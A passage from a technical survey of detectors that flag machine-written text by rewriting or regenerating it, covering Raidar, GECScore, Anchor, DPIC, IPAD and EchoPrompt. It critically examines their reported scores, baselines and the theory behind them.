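| Revise-Detect | 84.5% | 79.7% |

The classifier was almost always right on familiar text, while Revise-Detect misclassified about one text in six. Its accuracy on government reports was only 69%, even with a threshold chosen for that dataset.

On unfamiliar text, Revise-Detect did better than the classifier, although the result depended on the classifier's training data. The classifier did little better than guessing when trained on Reddit answers (52.7%) or news summaries (51.2%). But when trained on government reports, it averaged 83.6% on the other datasets, slightly more than Revise-Detect's 82.7%. Zhu and colleagues did not train a classifier on several datasets together, which would be an obvious way to improve it on new subjects.

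In another test, the word "Answer:" or "Summarization:" was added to every human text in the training set. The classifier apparently learned to look for the added word, and its accuracy on other datasets fell to between 54% and 56%. Revise-Detect's accuracy stayed between 80% and 86%. Real datasets can contain similar clues by accident, such as differences in formatting.

### Raidar's three kinds of rewrite

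In *Raidar*, Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) start from the same idea but measure change in characters and use a small classifier to weigh the results. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rewriter, with prompts including "Help me polish this" and "Concise this for me and keep all the information".

The basic measurement is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Raidar converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

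D(x, s) = 1 − Levenshtein(s, x) / max(len(s), len(x))

Here x is the passage, s is the rewrite, and "Levenshtein" is the edit distance between them. Dividing by the length of the longer text makes short and long passages comparable.

Suppose a model wrote "The staff were friendly and helpful." and the rewriter returns "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Adding "very" and a space takes five insertions, and the longer sentence has 41 characters. The similarity is 1 − 5/41, or 0.88.

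Now suppose a person wrote "The guys there were so nice!" and the rewriter returns "The staff there were very nice." Changing "guys" to "staff" takes five character edits, "so" to "very" takes four, and the punctuation takes one, for a total of 10. The longer of the two sentences has 31 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 10/31, or about 0.68. Both rewrites keep the meaning, but the second changes much more of the wording.

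Mao and colleagues apply this measurement in three ways. They call the first invariance, which is how little the passage changes when the rewriter F edits it with a prompt p:

L = D(F(p, x), x)

Revision-based detectors use several prompts, each of which gives a separate value. They also count the groups of consecutive words that the passage and its rewrite share, and divide the total by the length of the passage.

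Equivariance tests whether a passage survives a round trip. The rewriter transforms the passage with a prompt T, rewrites the result, and then undoes the transformation with an opposite prompt T⁻¹. The detector compares the outcome with a direct rewrite:

L = D(F(T⁻¹, F(p, F(T, x))), F(p, x))

One transformation rewrites the text to mean the opposite, so applying it twice should restore the original. In an example from the paper, a person's review began "Awesome little shop". The first rewrite changed this to "Terrible big shop", and the second changed it to "Amazing small boutique". A GPT review of the same shop praised its "knowledgeable and passionate owner", who was "knowledgeable and enthusiastic" after both rewrites.

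For uncertainty, the rewriter edits the passage K times with the same prompt, and the detector compares the rewrites x′₁ to x′ₖ with one another:

U = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ D(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)

Mao and colleagues expected rewrites of a machine-written passage to vary less than rewrites of a human-written one. Their formula measures this variation by comparing each pair of rewrites and adding up the results, without using the original passage. In practice, the classifier receives each pair's result separately instead of the sum.

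A classifier then turns the measurements into a verdict. For most datasets, Mao and colleagues used logistic regression, which learns a weight for each measurement and converts the weighted sum into a probability. For student essays, they used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, because it did better on them. Both classifiers learn from labelled human and machine texts, so Raidar is not a zero-shot detector, even though it needs only the rewriter's text output.

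### How good Raidar's scores are

Mao and colleagues report F1, so the baseline is the score for labelling every text machine-written. It is 66.7 for their code, Yelp and arXiv datasets, which are evenly balanced, and lower for their other datasets, which contain more human than machine texts. The news dataset, for example, has 479 machine texts and 730 human ones, so its baseline is 2 × 479 / (2 × 479 + 730), or 56.8. The baselines in the table assume that the test sets had the same proportions of human and machine texts as the full datasets.

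| Dataset | Labelling everything machine-written | Best rival | Invariance | Equivariance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 56.8 | 54.7 | 60.3 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Creative writing | 59.9 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Student essays | 55.1 | 52.3 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 57.7 |
| Python code | 66.7 | 67.4 | 95.4 | 80.6 | 77.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | 71.5 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 |
| arXiv abstracts | 66.7 | 76.8 | 81.9 | 75.7 | 83.3 |

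All of Raidar's scores here are above the baseline, but on news and creative writing its invariance score beats it by only about three points. Competing detectors often did no better than the baseline. DetectGPT, for example, scored 66.67 on arXiv abstracts, the same as it would get by flagging every text. The paper's headline gain of up to 29 points is over Ghostbuster, a trained detector that uses token probabilities, on the code dataset. Ghostbuster scored 65.97 there, slightly below the baseline.

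The classifier did worse when Mao and colleagues trained it on one kind of text and tested it on another. They report nine such scores, covering the three measurements on news, creative writing and essays. Eight are below the baseline of a detector that flags every text, and the ninth exceeds it by 0.1. The scores still beat Ghostbuster's in all but one case, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness.

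*Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (2025), a study of language models in scholarly writing, suggests that Raidar's weaker results come from rewriting single sentences instead of full texts. The passages were short, with a median human text of 38 words in the news dataset and 21 in creative writing. But Raidar did well on Yelp reviews, where the human median was also 21 words, and its F1 was only 64.8 on student essays, which had a median of 96 words.

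Some of the high scores may also come from similarities between the prompts used to generate the texts and those used to rewrite them. News, creative writing and essays came from an existing collection, and text-davinci-003 wrote the machine texts for the first two. Mao and colleagues made the other three datasets with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also the rewriter. For the machine-written Yelp reviews, they asked it for a "very short and concise review" based on a human one, and their arXiv prompt also asked for a concise abstract. A rewriter told to make a text concise has less to remove if the text is already concise.

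The code result also rests on a small dataset of 164 human and 164 machine programs. A detector that caught 31 machine programs and made three errors in total would score an F1 of 95.38, so a few more mistakes would lower the score noticeably.

### New source models and other rewriters

Mao and colleagues tested whether Raidar could detect text from a source model that was missing from its training data. In each cell below, the first F1 score is for a classifier trained on text from that source model, and the second is for one trained on text from other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the rewriter throughout.

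| Source model | Code | Yelp reviews | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (a small GPT-3 model) | 96.9; 62.1 | 96.2; 72.7 | 97.1; 70.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 84.9; 75.4 | 65.8; 51.1 | 76.5; 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.4; 91.4 | 87.8; 71.4 | 81.9; 48.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.0; 83.1 | 83.4; 79.7 | 84.2; 74.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | 98.5; 71.0 | 89.3; 89.3 | 97.9; 74.4 |

Scores usually fell on text from unseen models, sometimes by more than 30 points. If these test sets were also balanced, four of the 15 scores are below the baseline of 66.7. GPT-4 Turbo's text was easier to detect than this pattern suggests, perhaps because the classifier had learned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closely related model. Raidar's scores also fell sharply when Mao and colleagues prompted the source model to evade it, unless the training data included such prompts.

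The choice of rewriter mattered too. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the best results on all six datasets, and on code it scored 95.4 while the other three scored between 77.4 and 85.3. The results only partly support Mao and colleagues' conclusion that a larger rewriter improves detection, since the smaller Ada beat text-davinci-002 on three of the six datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead was also largest on the three datasets where it had written the machine texts, so it may have done well there because it was the source model.

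Adding measurements did not reliably improve detection. Combining GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites with Ada's raised F1 on arXiv abstracts from 81.9 to 92.9 but lowered it on Yelp reviews from 87.8 to 85.7. Putting invariance, equivariance and uncertainty into one classifier lowered the score on news from 60.3 to 53.7, below the baseline. The news dataset has only about 1,200 texts, so the classifier may have fitted accidental patterns in the extra measurements.

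In *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025) replaced Raidar's classifier with a threshold on edit distance. On a dataset built from *New York Times* articles, this version was right 53% of the time. Six out of seven test texts were machine-written, so labelling every text machine-written would have been right 86% of the time. The method also did worse than guessing at identifying which of six models wrote a text. Results this poor suggest a badly placed threshold or another problem with the set-up, so they are weak evidence about Raidar itself.

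### Asking only for grammar corrections

Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wrote This?*, limit the rewriter to correcting grammar, whereas a general request to revise lets it change almost anything. Their detector, GECScore, assumes that a language model will find more grammatical errors in human writing than in machine writing. To check this, they had GPT-4o mark errors in news articles and stories. It typically found 10 to 30 errors in human texts, and between 0 and 10 in machine texts, often almost none.

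The model may correct things that a human editor would not consider errors. The news articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC stories, and professional journalists are unlikely to have left so many mistakes in them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat informal grammar or a personal habit as an error, and they count this tendency as part of the signal.

GECScore sends the passage to GPT-4o mini with the instruction "Correct the grammar errors in the following text". It then compares the two versions with ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words they share. If the similarity is above a threshold, GECScore classifies the passage as machine-written. Wu and colleagues set this threshold on labelled samples using the same rule as in *DetectRL*, and about 256 samples were enough for stable results.

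They tested it on XSum and on Reddit fiction from Writing Prompts, using passages of at least 300 words and machine texts from five source models. The probability methods used GPT-Neo-2.7B as a surrogate. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five source models.

| Detector | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GECScore with GPT-4o mini | 0.980 | 0.992 |
| GECScore with CoEdIT-L | 0.948 | 0.981 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.908 | 0.973 |
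| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.845 | 0.992 |
| Revise-Detect | 0.852 | 0.836 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-base detector | 0.700 | 0.686 |

GECScore's overall average was 0.986. Its advantage over Fast-DetectGPT came from the news articles, since the two scored almost the same on stories. The paper reports that GECScore beat the supervised detectors by 29 points, but OpenAI had trained those detectors on text from GPT-2, a much older model. So the experiment doesn't show how GECScore compares with a classifier trained on text from the models in the test.

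Revise-Detect did worse than plain log-likelihood on both datasets. Its results also varied widely between source models. On stories, its AUROC was 0.990 for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 0.586 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GECScore's AUROC stayed above 0.94 for every source model on both datasets.

CoEdIT-L is a small open model trained to edit text, so anyone can run GECScore on their own hardware without paying for an API. Because it tends to rephrase less than a general chat model, Wu and colleagues take its good results as evidence that grammatical errors provide most of the signal. They attribute GPT-4o mini's even better results to its stylistic preferences.

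ROUGE-2 was the best of 12 similarity measures for GECScore with GPT-4o mini but the worst of six for Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks differ. A general revision changes many words even in machine text, so a measure that counts synonyms as similar has an advantage. A grammar correction leaves most words alone, so a measure sensitive to every altered word pair can detect the few changes.

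A threshold chosen on one dataset worked fairly well on the other. Wu and colleagues report scores of 0.976 for stories and 0.941 for news, compared with 0.932 and 0.660 for Fast-DetectGPT. They call these scores AUROC, but AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the figures probably describe the final verdicts.

GECScore needs complete sentences, because the rewriter may finish a fragment, adding a change unrelated to grammar. It also works less well on passages of around 100 words. Anyone who knows how it works can try to evade it by adding a few mistakes to a machine text, although Wu and colleagues argue that this would make the writing worse.

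### Rewriting program code

Token probabilities are less useful for detecting AI-written code because the syntax often dictates the next token. In Python, for instance, the first line of a function definition has to end with a colon, whoever writes it. Ye, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, estimated that more than 70% of code tokens have an entropy below 1, which means they are easy to predict and give almost no evidence of who wrote the code.

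Their detector removes comments and blank lines, then asks a rewriter to explain the program and write a new version. It does this m times and averages the similarity:

score(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ cos(M(x), M(x′ᵢ))

Here x is the program and x′ᵢ is one of its rewrites. M is a model that turns code into a list of numbers, and the cosine (cos) measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. Ye and colleagues trained M on about 300,000 pieces of code without labels marking them as human- or machine-written. The detector is therefore zero-shot in the usual sense, despite this training.

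The paper evaluates the rewriting detector on two sets of Python problems, APPS and the easier MBPP, with code from four source models. The detector's best average AUROC was 0.813 on APPS and 0.818 on MBPP, compared with 0.675 and 0.634 for the best probability method. The gains of 20.5% and 29.1% that the paper reports are relative, and the absolute differences are 14 and 18 points. GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier scored between 0.46 and 0.60. On C++ programs, the rewriting detector averaged 0.88. The comparison did not include Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars.

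More rewrites improved detection up to a point. With the open model CodeLlama as the rewriter, average AUROC on APPS rose from 0.738 with two rewrites to 0.785 with four and 0.802 with eight. In a separate test, the gains levelled off at around 20 to 32 rewrites.

The best rewriter depended on the source model. On MBPP, CodeLlama detected its own code with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.677 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same programs. For code from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly better, at 0.840 compared with CodeLlama's 0.818. Ye and colleagues think a rewriter works best when its training resembles that of the source model.

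Both the rewriting and the similarity comparison improved detection of CodeLlama's programs on APPS. Replacing the rewrites with DetectGPT's technique of masking and refilling small spans lowered AUROC from 0.878 to 0.746. Keeping the rewrites but comparing average log-rank instead of similarity lowered it to 0.753.

Renaming variables and functions can defeat the detector without changing what the program does. Ye and colleagues replaced some of these names in machine-written programs with meaningless ones. The rewriters tended to restore descriptive names, which made the code look heavily edited and therefore human. With half of the names replaced, the verdicts were no better than guessing.

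## Can a detector recover the prompt and compare a fresh answer?

A regeneration-based detector gives a language model the question that a suspect essay answers, then measures how closely the model's essay resembles the suspect one. If the question is unknown, the detector first has to infer one from the essay.

Two answers to the same question resemble each other regardless of who wrote them. For example, any two descriptions of photosynthesis will mention sunlight and carbon dioxide, so the detector has to find similarities that the shared topic doesn't explain.

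### Peer reviews, where the task is known

Everyone who reviews a scientific paper responds to the same document, and the conference organisers have a copy of it. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, use that document to detect AI-written reviews. Their method, Anchor, gives a language model the paper with a generic request for a review. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then processes this reference review and the suspect review. The score is the cosine of the two lists:

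score = cos(E(reference review), E(suspect review))

Here E is the embedding model. Because the source model is usually unknown, Anchor generates one reference review with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and flags the suspect review if it is similar enough to any of the three. The method doesn't use token probabilities, and it uses labelled reviews only to set its threshold.

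The benchmark contains 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences. People wrote half of the reviews, although the paper's abstract describes them all as AI-written. Five language models wrote the other half, using prompts that included the conference's guidelines and the human reviewer's decision. The main tests use only reviews from before ChatGPT's release, so the human ones are very unlikely to contain AI text.

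The table shows the share of AI-written reviews caught at target false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. Binoculars was the best of 18 existing detectors.

| Source model | Anchor | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.5%; 88.8% | 17.1%; 45.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7%; 86.5% | 61.5%; 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6%; 81.8% | 43.5%; 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.5%; 92.1% | 99.4%; 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6%; 36.8% | 98.4%; 99.2% |

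Anchor's big advantage is on GPT-4o. On the two open models, Qwen and Llama, Binoculars caught nearly all the reviews, while Anchor missed most of Llama's. Neither model wrote any of the reference reviews, so that can't fully explain why Anchor missed Llama's. Yu, Luo and colleagues suggest that Llama's reviews may differ so much from those of the three commercial models that they are no closer to the reference reviews than human reviews are.

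DNA-GPT, one of the 18 baselines, is missing from the results for the three commercial models, which leave out any detector that caught less than 1% of AI reviews at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Flagging reviews at random would have done about as well. However, the test did not run DNA-GPT as designed. Yu, Luo and colleagues ran the baselines with a toolkit's default settings, and in their timing tests every method except Anchor ran on a local graphics card, so DNA-GPT apparently continued the reviews with a local model instead of GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude. It also was not given the papers, so it had to predict the second half of a review from the first.

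Anchor depends heavily on the embedding model. The figures above were obtained with an OpenAI model. With an open alternative from Jina AI, the detection rate at the 1% target fell to 71% for GPT-4o, 53% for Gemini and 45% for Claude. The rates for Gemini and Claude are more than 30 points below those of Binoculars, though the paper calls such results comparable.

The wording of the reviewer's prompt mattered much less. At the 1% target, Anchor detected 96.8% of the reviews GPT-4o wrote in roles such as a "nitpicky" or "innovative" reviewer, compared with 98.1% for the standard prompt on papers from the same conference. The submitted paper seems to determine most of what the model writes, so the detector can work without the exact instruction.

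Classifiers trained on these reviews did better still when the test reviews came from the same model as the training reviews. A RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-4o's reviews detected all of GPT-4o's test reviews, 96% of Gemini's and 70% of Claude's at the 1% target. One trained on Claude's reviews detected only 3.5% of Gemini's. The paper reports no classifier trained on reviews from all three models, which would be the natural comparison for a method that uses reference reviews from all three.

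### Turning a passage back into a question

A detector usually receives a passage without the document or question that prompted it. In *GPT Paternity Test*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2023) proposed GPT-Pat, a detector that treats any passage as an answer and asks ChatGPT what question it might answer. It then asks ChatGPT that question, with a length limit based on the original passage. The name refers to their hypothesis of "genetic inheritance", that a model gives similar answers to similar questions because everything it writes derives from the same training data.

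GPT-Pat runs both texts through the same embedding model, then gives the two embeddings and their cosine similarity to a classifier. All it needs from ChatGPT is text, but it is a supervised detector, because the classifier is trained on labelled examples. It averaged 94.57% accuracy on four datasets covering subjects outside its training data, which the paper reports as 12.34% better than a RoBERTa classifier.

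In one example, the original request was "Please explain what is 'Spatial index'?" From ChatGPT's answer, the detector inferred a longer question, asking what a spatial index is and how it helps to "efficiently store and query data" about objects in a geometric space. ChatGPT's new answer opened with the same sentence as the original. A human's answer to the same request mostly described spatial databases, so the detector inferred a question about those, and the new answer shared much less of the human's wording.

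The inferred question in this example contains a long phrase from the passage, and a rewriter given that phrase is likely to reuse it, whoever wrote the passage. This probably doesn't explain the whole match, because in a later paper by the same team, ChatGPT gives the same opening sentence in reply to the original question.

*DPIC*, published by Yu, Qi and colleagues in 2024, revises the earlier method. It keeps the question-guessing step but uses a larger embedding model and no longer gives the classifier the cosine similarity. The classifier was trained on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and tested on news, stories and biomedical answers that were not in HC3. With ChatGPT as the rewriter, average AUROC was 0.96 for text from ChatGPT, 0.97 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for Claude 3 Opus. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.96, 0.91 and 0.96, respectively.

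DPIC also far outperformed DNA-GPT, but most of that gain did not come from inferring the prompt. Yu, Qi and colleagues built an intermediate version that continues a passage, as DNA-GPT does, then passes the embeddings to a trained classifier. The figures below are average AUROC by source model, with Vicuna-7B as the rewriter for all three detectors.

| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
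|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-GPT | 0.644 | 0.553 | 0.685 |
| Continuation with a trained classifier | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.915 |
| DPIC | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.988 |

Replacing the n-gram score with embeddings and a trained classifier accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. Inferring the question and generating a full new answer account for the rest.

The classifier may not rely mainly on comparing the texts. It receives the two embeddings side by side, so it can learn what machine writing looks like from the passage alone. When Yu, Qi and colleagues gave it only the absolute difference between the embeddings, AUROC on ChatGPT's stories fell from 0.982 to 0.898, which they attribute to lost information. The paper does not test a classifier trained on the passage's embedding alone, which would have shown how much the new answer contributes.

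### How close does the guess have to be?

Many prompts can produce the same text. "Explain spatial indexes", "What is a spatial index?" and "Write a paragraph on spatial indexes for a database course" could produce nearly identical answers, so nobody can be sure which one the writer used. Yu, Qi and colleagues call fully recovering the prompt "almost impossible", but did not measure how often it succeeds.

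A model can often infer a short question approximately from its answer. In a small check for DNA-GPT, Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 20 inferred questions closely matched the originals. Even having the true question does not always help, since DNA-GPT sometimes scored better without it.

An inferred prompt can work better than the real one. Yu, Qi and colleagues took passages written in answer to HC3 questions and compared them with new answers to the original question and to the inferred one. When GPT-4 or Claude 3 had written the passage, the answers to the inferred question were closer to it in meaning. The researchers suggest that the original prompts were often vague, so the model could answer differently each time, while the inferred prompt takes its details from the passage.

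But those details go into the prompt for human passages as well. If the prompt is vague, the model's new answer drifts from its old one, so machine text may look human. Adding detail to the prompt for a human passage gives the model the writer's own points, which may make the passage look machine-written.

### Training a model to infer the prompt

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *IPAD*, replace the request for a question with a model trained for the task. They fine-tuned Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, on 45,400 pairs of texts and prompts, about a third of them from a collection of student essays called OUTFOX. IPAD then offers two ways to reach a verdict:

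- The first version asks a second fine-tuned model whether the inferred prompt could have produced the passage.
- The second version has GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the inferred prompt, then asks a fine-tuned model whether the passage and the new answer both come from a language model with a similar prompt.

Each of these judging models was trained on 28,800 labelled examples based on the same essays. IPAD therefore needs a lot of training, but it doesn't need token probabilities from the source model.

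Training made the inferred prompts more accurate, but not exact. On a scale of similarity in meaning where 1 means identical, the trained model's prompts for machine-written essays scored 0.69 against the originals, compared with 0.46 for DPIC's method. For student essays, the scores were 0.57 and 0.42. The test was easy because the model had already been trained on essay prompts of the same kind.

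IPAD's second version correctly identified 99.7% of human essays and all of ChatGPT's on OUTFOX. It averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on news, stories, abstracts and reviews from *DetectRL*, which it had not trained on. Because IPAD returns only "yes" or "no", its AUROC is the average of the shares of human and machine texts it classifies correctly. Users also have no score threshold to adjust, so they have no simple way to lower the false positive rate.

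Chen and colleagues also tried the comparison without a trained classifier, which is the most direct test of the underlying idea. They measured the similarity between each essay and its regenerated version and chose the threshold with the best average accuracy.

| Comparison | Human essays wrongly flagged | Machine essays caught |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 38.8% | 95.2% |
| BARTScore | 57.4% | 97.2% |
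| IPAD's trained judge, second version | 0.3% | 100% |

Machine essays nearly always resembled the new answer, but so did many student essays. Students answering an essay question make many of the points a model would make, and a general measure of similarity cannot distinguish shared points from shared authorship. Asking ChatGPT to judge did not help. It compared each essay with either the new answer or the inferred prompt, and wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the human essays in one set-up and seven-eighths in the other.

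The trained judge solved this problem on familiar essays, though it is unclear how much its performance depended on the comparison. Chen and colleagues report that similarly fine-tuned models performed poorly when given only the passage or only the inferred prompt. But the RoBERTa-base detector in their evaluation, which is also given only the passage, averaged 93% on ChatGPT's essays.

### When the prompt contains private material

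A prompt can include pages of notes, an earlier draft or examples of the writer's style. A detector cannot recover an instruction that leaves no trace in the output, such as one to avoid mentioning a rival product. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not fully reconstruct prompts that contain worked examples.

In a test of this kind from the peer-review benchmark, Yu, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reduce human reviews to bullet points, then write full reviews from those points alone. This imitates a reviewer who jots down opinions and leaves the writing to a model. Anchor caught 5.8% of the 500 resulting reviews at the 0.1% false positive target and 18.6% at the 1% target, where the actual false positive rate was 2.2%. A model wrote every sentence of these reviews, but the reference reviews used for comparison were generated from the paper under review and did not contain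 the reviewer's opinions.

Yu, Luo and colleagues regard the low rate as an advantage because the ideas came from a person, so the use may be legitimate. That argument suits a conference that cares about who judged the paper. For an organisation that wants to know who wrote the words, the low rate means the detector misses more than four texts in five.

### A generic prompt instead of a guess

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Once a Response, Always a Response* that most machine text began as an assistant's reply to a request, and that some trace of this remains even when the request is gone. Their August 2026 detector, EchoPrompt, uses an approach they call latent prompt restoration, though it doesn't guess or recover the actual prompt or generate a new answer.

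EchoPrompt puts the same introduction in front of every passage. It describes the reader as a "helpful, versatile, and intelligent AI assistant" and presents the passage as that assistant's own reply to a user. Two versions of an open model then score the passage. One is the base model, trained only to predict text, and the other has had further training to follow instructions. The score is the average difference per token:

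score = (1/(n − 1)) Σₜ [ log p_inst(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log p_base(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

Here c is the introduction, n is the number of tokens, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. The instruction-trained model is given the introduction and the passage, while the base model is given only the passage. If their average log probabilities are −1.8 and −2.3, the score is 0.5. Subtracting the base model's average keeps a passage from scoring highly just because its words are common. A higher score suggests machine text.

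To check that the introduction itself matters, Bao, Ren and colleagues used a single base model to score passages with and without it. The introduction raised the probability of machine text more than that of human text in all four model families they tried.

With two versions of Llama-3-8B, EchoPrompt averaged an AUROC of 0.956 over five test settings and caught 81.9% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. IRM, an earlier detector that also compares a base model with its instruction-trained version, averaged an AUROC of 0.949 and caught 73.1%. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from comparing the two models, and the introduction helps mainly when false positives must be rare.

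EchoPrompt trains no classifier, although its developers chose the introduction by testing candidates on labelled texts from HC3. It needs token probabilities from two models, so someone who can only exchange text with a chatbot can't run it. In this respect it is closer to Binoculars than to GPT-Pat.

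## Why would a model change its own kind of writing less?

When a model continues or revises a passage, the result tends to stay closer to the original if the original was machine-written. For continuation, the main explanation is that models write more probable text than people do. For revision, researchers have suggested that rewriting pulls any text towards what a model would write, or that a rewriter leaves probable text alone. Another possibility is that the rewriter mostly corrects errors and rough style. These explanations differ on whether the rewriter has to be the model that wrote the text, and on which human writers a detector will wrongly flag.

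### The likelihood gap

Yang and colleagues based DNA-GPT on the likelihood-gap hypothesis. It concerns endings that a model and people write after the same opening. The hypothesis is that the model's endings have a higher log probability under the model, on average, by more than some positive amount Δ:

E_{Y~m}[log m(Y)] − E_{Y~h}[log m(Y)] > Δ

Here m is the model's distribution over endings and h is the human distribution.

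Two standard quantities show when this gap is positive. Entropy, H(m) = −Σ m log m, measures how varied the model's endings are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(h‖m) = Σ h log(h/m), measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit human endings, and is zero if they fit perfectly. The average for the model's endings is −H(m), and the average for human endings is −H(h) − KL(h‖m). Subtracting one from the other gives:

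gap = H(h) + KL(h‖m) − H(m)

The gap is therefore positive whenever human endings are more varied than the model's. It can be negative if the model's endings are more varied and its probabilities fit human writing fairly well.

Suppose an ending is a single word and only two words are possible. With natural logarithms, which give the results in units called nats, the gap can go either way:

| Human probabilities | Model probabilities | H(h) | KL(h‖m) | H(m) | Gap |
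|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.325 | +0.88 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.673 | −0.16 |

In the bottom row, people always choose the model's most likely word, while the model chooses it only 60% of the time. People may come close to this when they write contracts and official documents, which use many stock phrases.

Yang and colleagues base the hypothesis on the argument that models typically maximise probability as they write. This fits low temperatures better than unrestricted sampling. The paper that introduced nucleus sampling found that unrestricted sampling produced less probable text than people write, so the gap was negative. As direct evidence, Yang and colleagues plot scores for text-davinci-003 on Reddit questions. The human and machine scores clearly differ, but the plot covers only one model and one kind of text.

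The DNA-GPT paper also concludes that the hypothesis makes it "always possible to distinguish between humans and machines". The argument uses the total variation distance, d_TV, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The likelihood gap is at most B × d_TV, where B is the size of the log probability of the least likely ending. A positive gap therefore means the distributions differ, and a detector with perfect knowledge of both could do better than guessing.

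It might not do much better, though. If the gap is 25 nats and the least likely ending has a log probability of −1,000, the argument guarantees only that d_TV is at least 0.025. Yang and colleagues cite an upper bound of 1/2 + d_TV − d_TV²/2 on any detector's AUROC, which is about 0.525 when d_TV is 0.025. The true distance may be far larger, but the hypothesis alone doesn't imply that.

### Why shared phrases are a different signal

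DNA-GPT's text-only score depends on how often a new continuation repeats the original wording. At a single position, let m be the model's probability of writing a given word and h a human's. Summing over all possible words, two draws from the model match with probability Σm², and a human's word matches a draw from the model with probability Σhm.

With the top row's probabilities, the model would match its own word 82% of the time and the human's word 50% of the time. With the bottom row's probabilities, it would match its own word 52% of the time and the human's 60%, so the human text would look more machine-like.

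With three possible words, the likelihood gap can be positive even when the model matches human text more often than its own. Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and people's are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The likelihood gap is +0.20 nats, mainly because people use the model's least likely word one time in ten. But the model matches the human's word 54% of the time and its own only 51%. A very unlikely word greatly lowers a text's log probability, but it can prevent only one match. Yang and colleagues make a separate assumption about the distance between endings when they calculate how many continuations are needed, because the likelihood gap does not imply it.

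DNA-GPT counts only runs of at least four words. If every position had the same probabilities and the words were independent, the chance of matching four in a row would be the single-word chance raised to the fourth power. For the top row of the table, that is 0.82⁴ = 0.45 for machine text and 0.50⁴ = 0.06 for human text. Requiring four matching words instead of one would therefore raise the ratio between the two chances from 1.6 to about seven.

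The same calculation shows why varied sampling removes most of the signal. In the earlier "President" example, the probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11 give about a 0.21 chance of a match, if the other words are too rare to matter. Four such positions in a row would match about once in 550 attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance per word rises to about 0.52, and four in a row would match about once in 14 attempts. When matches are as rare as one in 550, most machine endings score close to zero, as human ones do. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* reports similarly weak results for DNA-GPT, whether it regenerated text at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.

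These figures don't estimate actual matching rates, because words in real text depend on the words before them. "Hand" is almost certain to follow "on the other", for example, so stock phrases match more often. Once a continuation takes up a different point, further matches become less likely. DNA-GPT also accepts a match anywhere in the ending, which gives each phrase more chances to match.

### Rewriting as projection

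A revision-based detector shows the rewriter the whole passage, so neither calculation applies directly. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-to-Distance*, explain revision with geometry instead. They treat each text as a point in space, much as an embedding model does, and the texts that the source model can write as a region M of that space. The point in M nearest to a text x is its projection, Π(x). They make three assumptions:

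1. Texts lie in a Hilbert space, where distances and angles work much as in ordinary geometry. The distance between x and y is |x − y|.
2. Projecting human texts onto M gives the distribution of the model's texts. If X follows the human distribution p, then Π(X) follows the model's distribution q.
3. For any human text x, the rewrite R(x) has the same distribution as R(Π(x)), the rewrite of its projection.

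The third assumption holds if the rewriter replaces a passage x with Π(x), the nearest text the model could have written, and then varies it at random. This gives R(x) = Π(x) + e, where e is a random change that keeps the text inside M, the set of texts the model could have written.

Proposition 1 states that rewriting changes human text at least as much as machine text, on average:

E_{X~p}|X − R(X)| ≥ E_{X~q}|X − R(X)|

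The two sides are equal only if all human text already lies in M. The proof also assumes that M is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and the straight line between any two of its points. The projection Π(x) is then at least as close as x to every point in M, including the rewrite. Under Assumptions 2 and 3, the average distance between Π(x) and the rewrite equals the average change to machine text.

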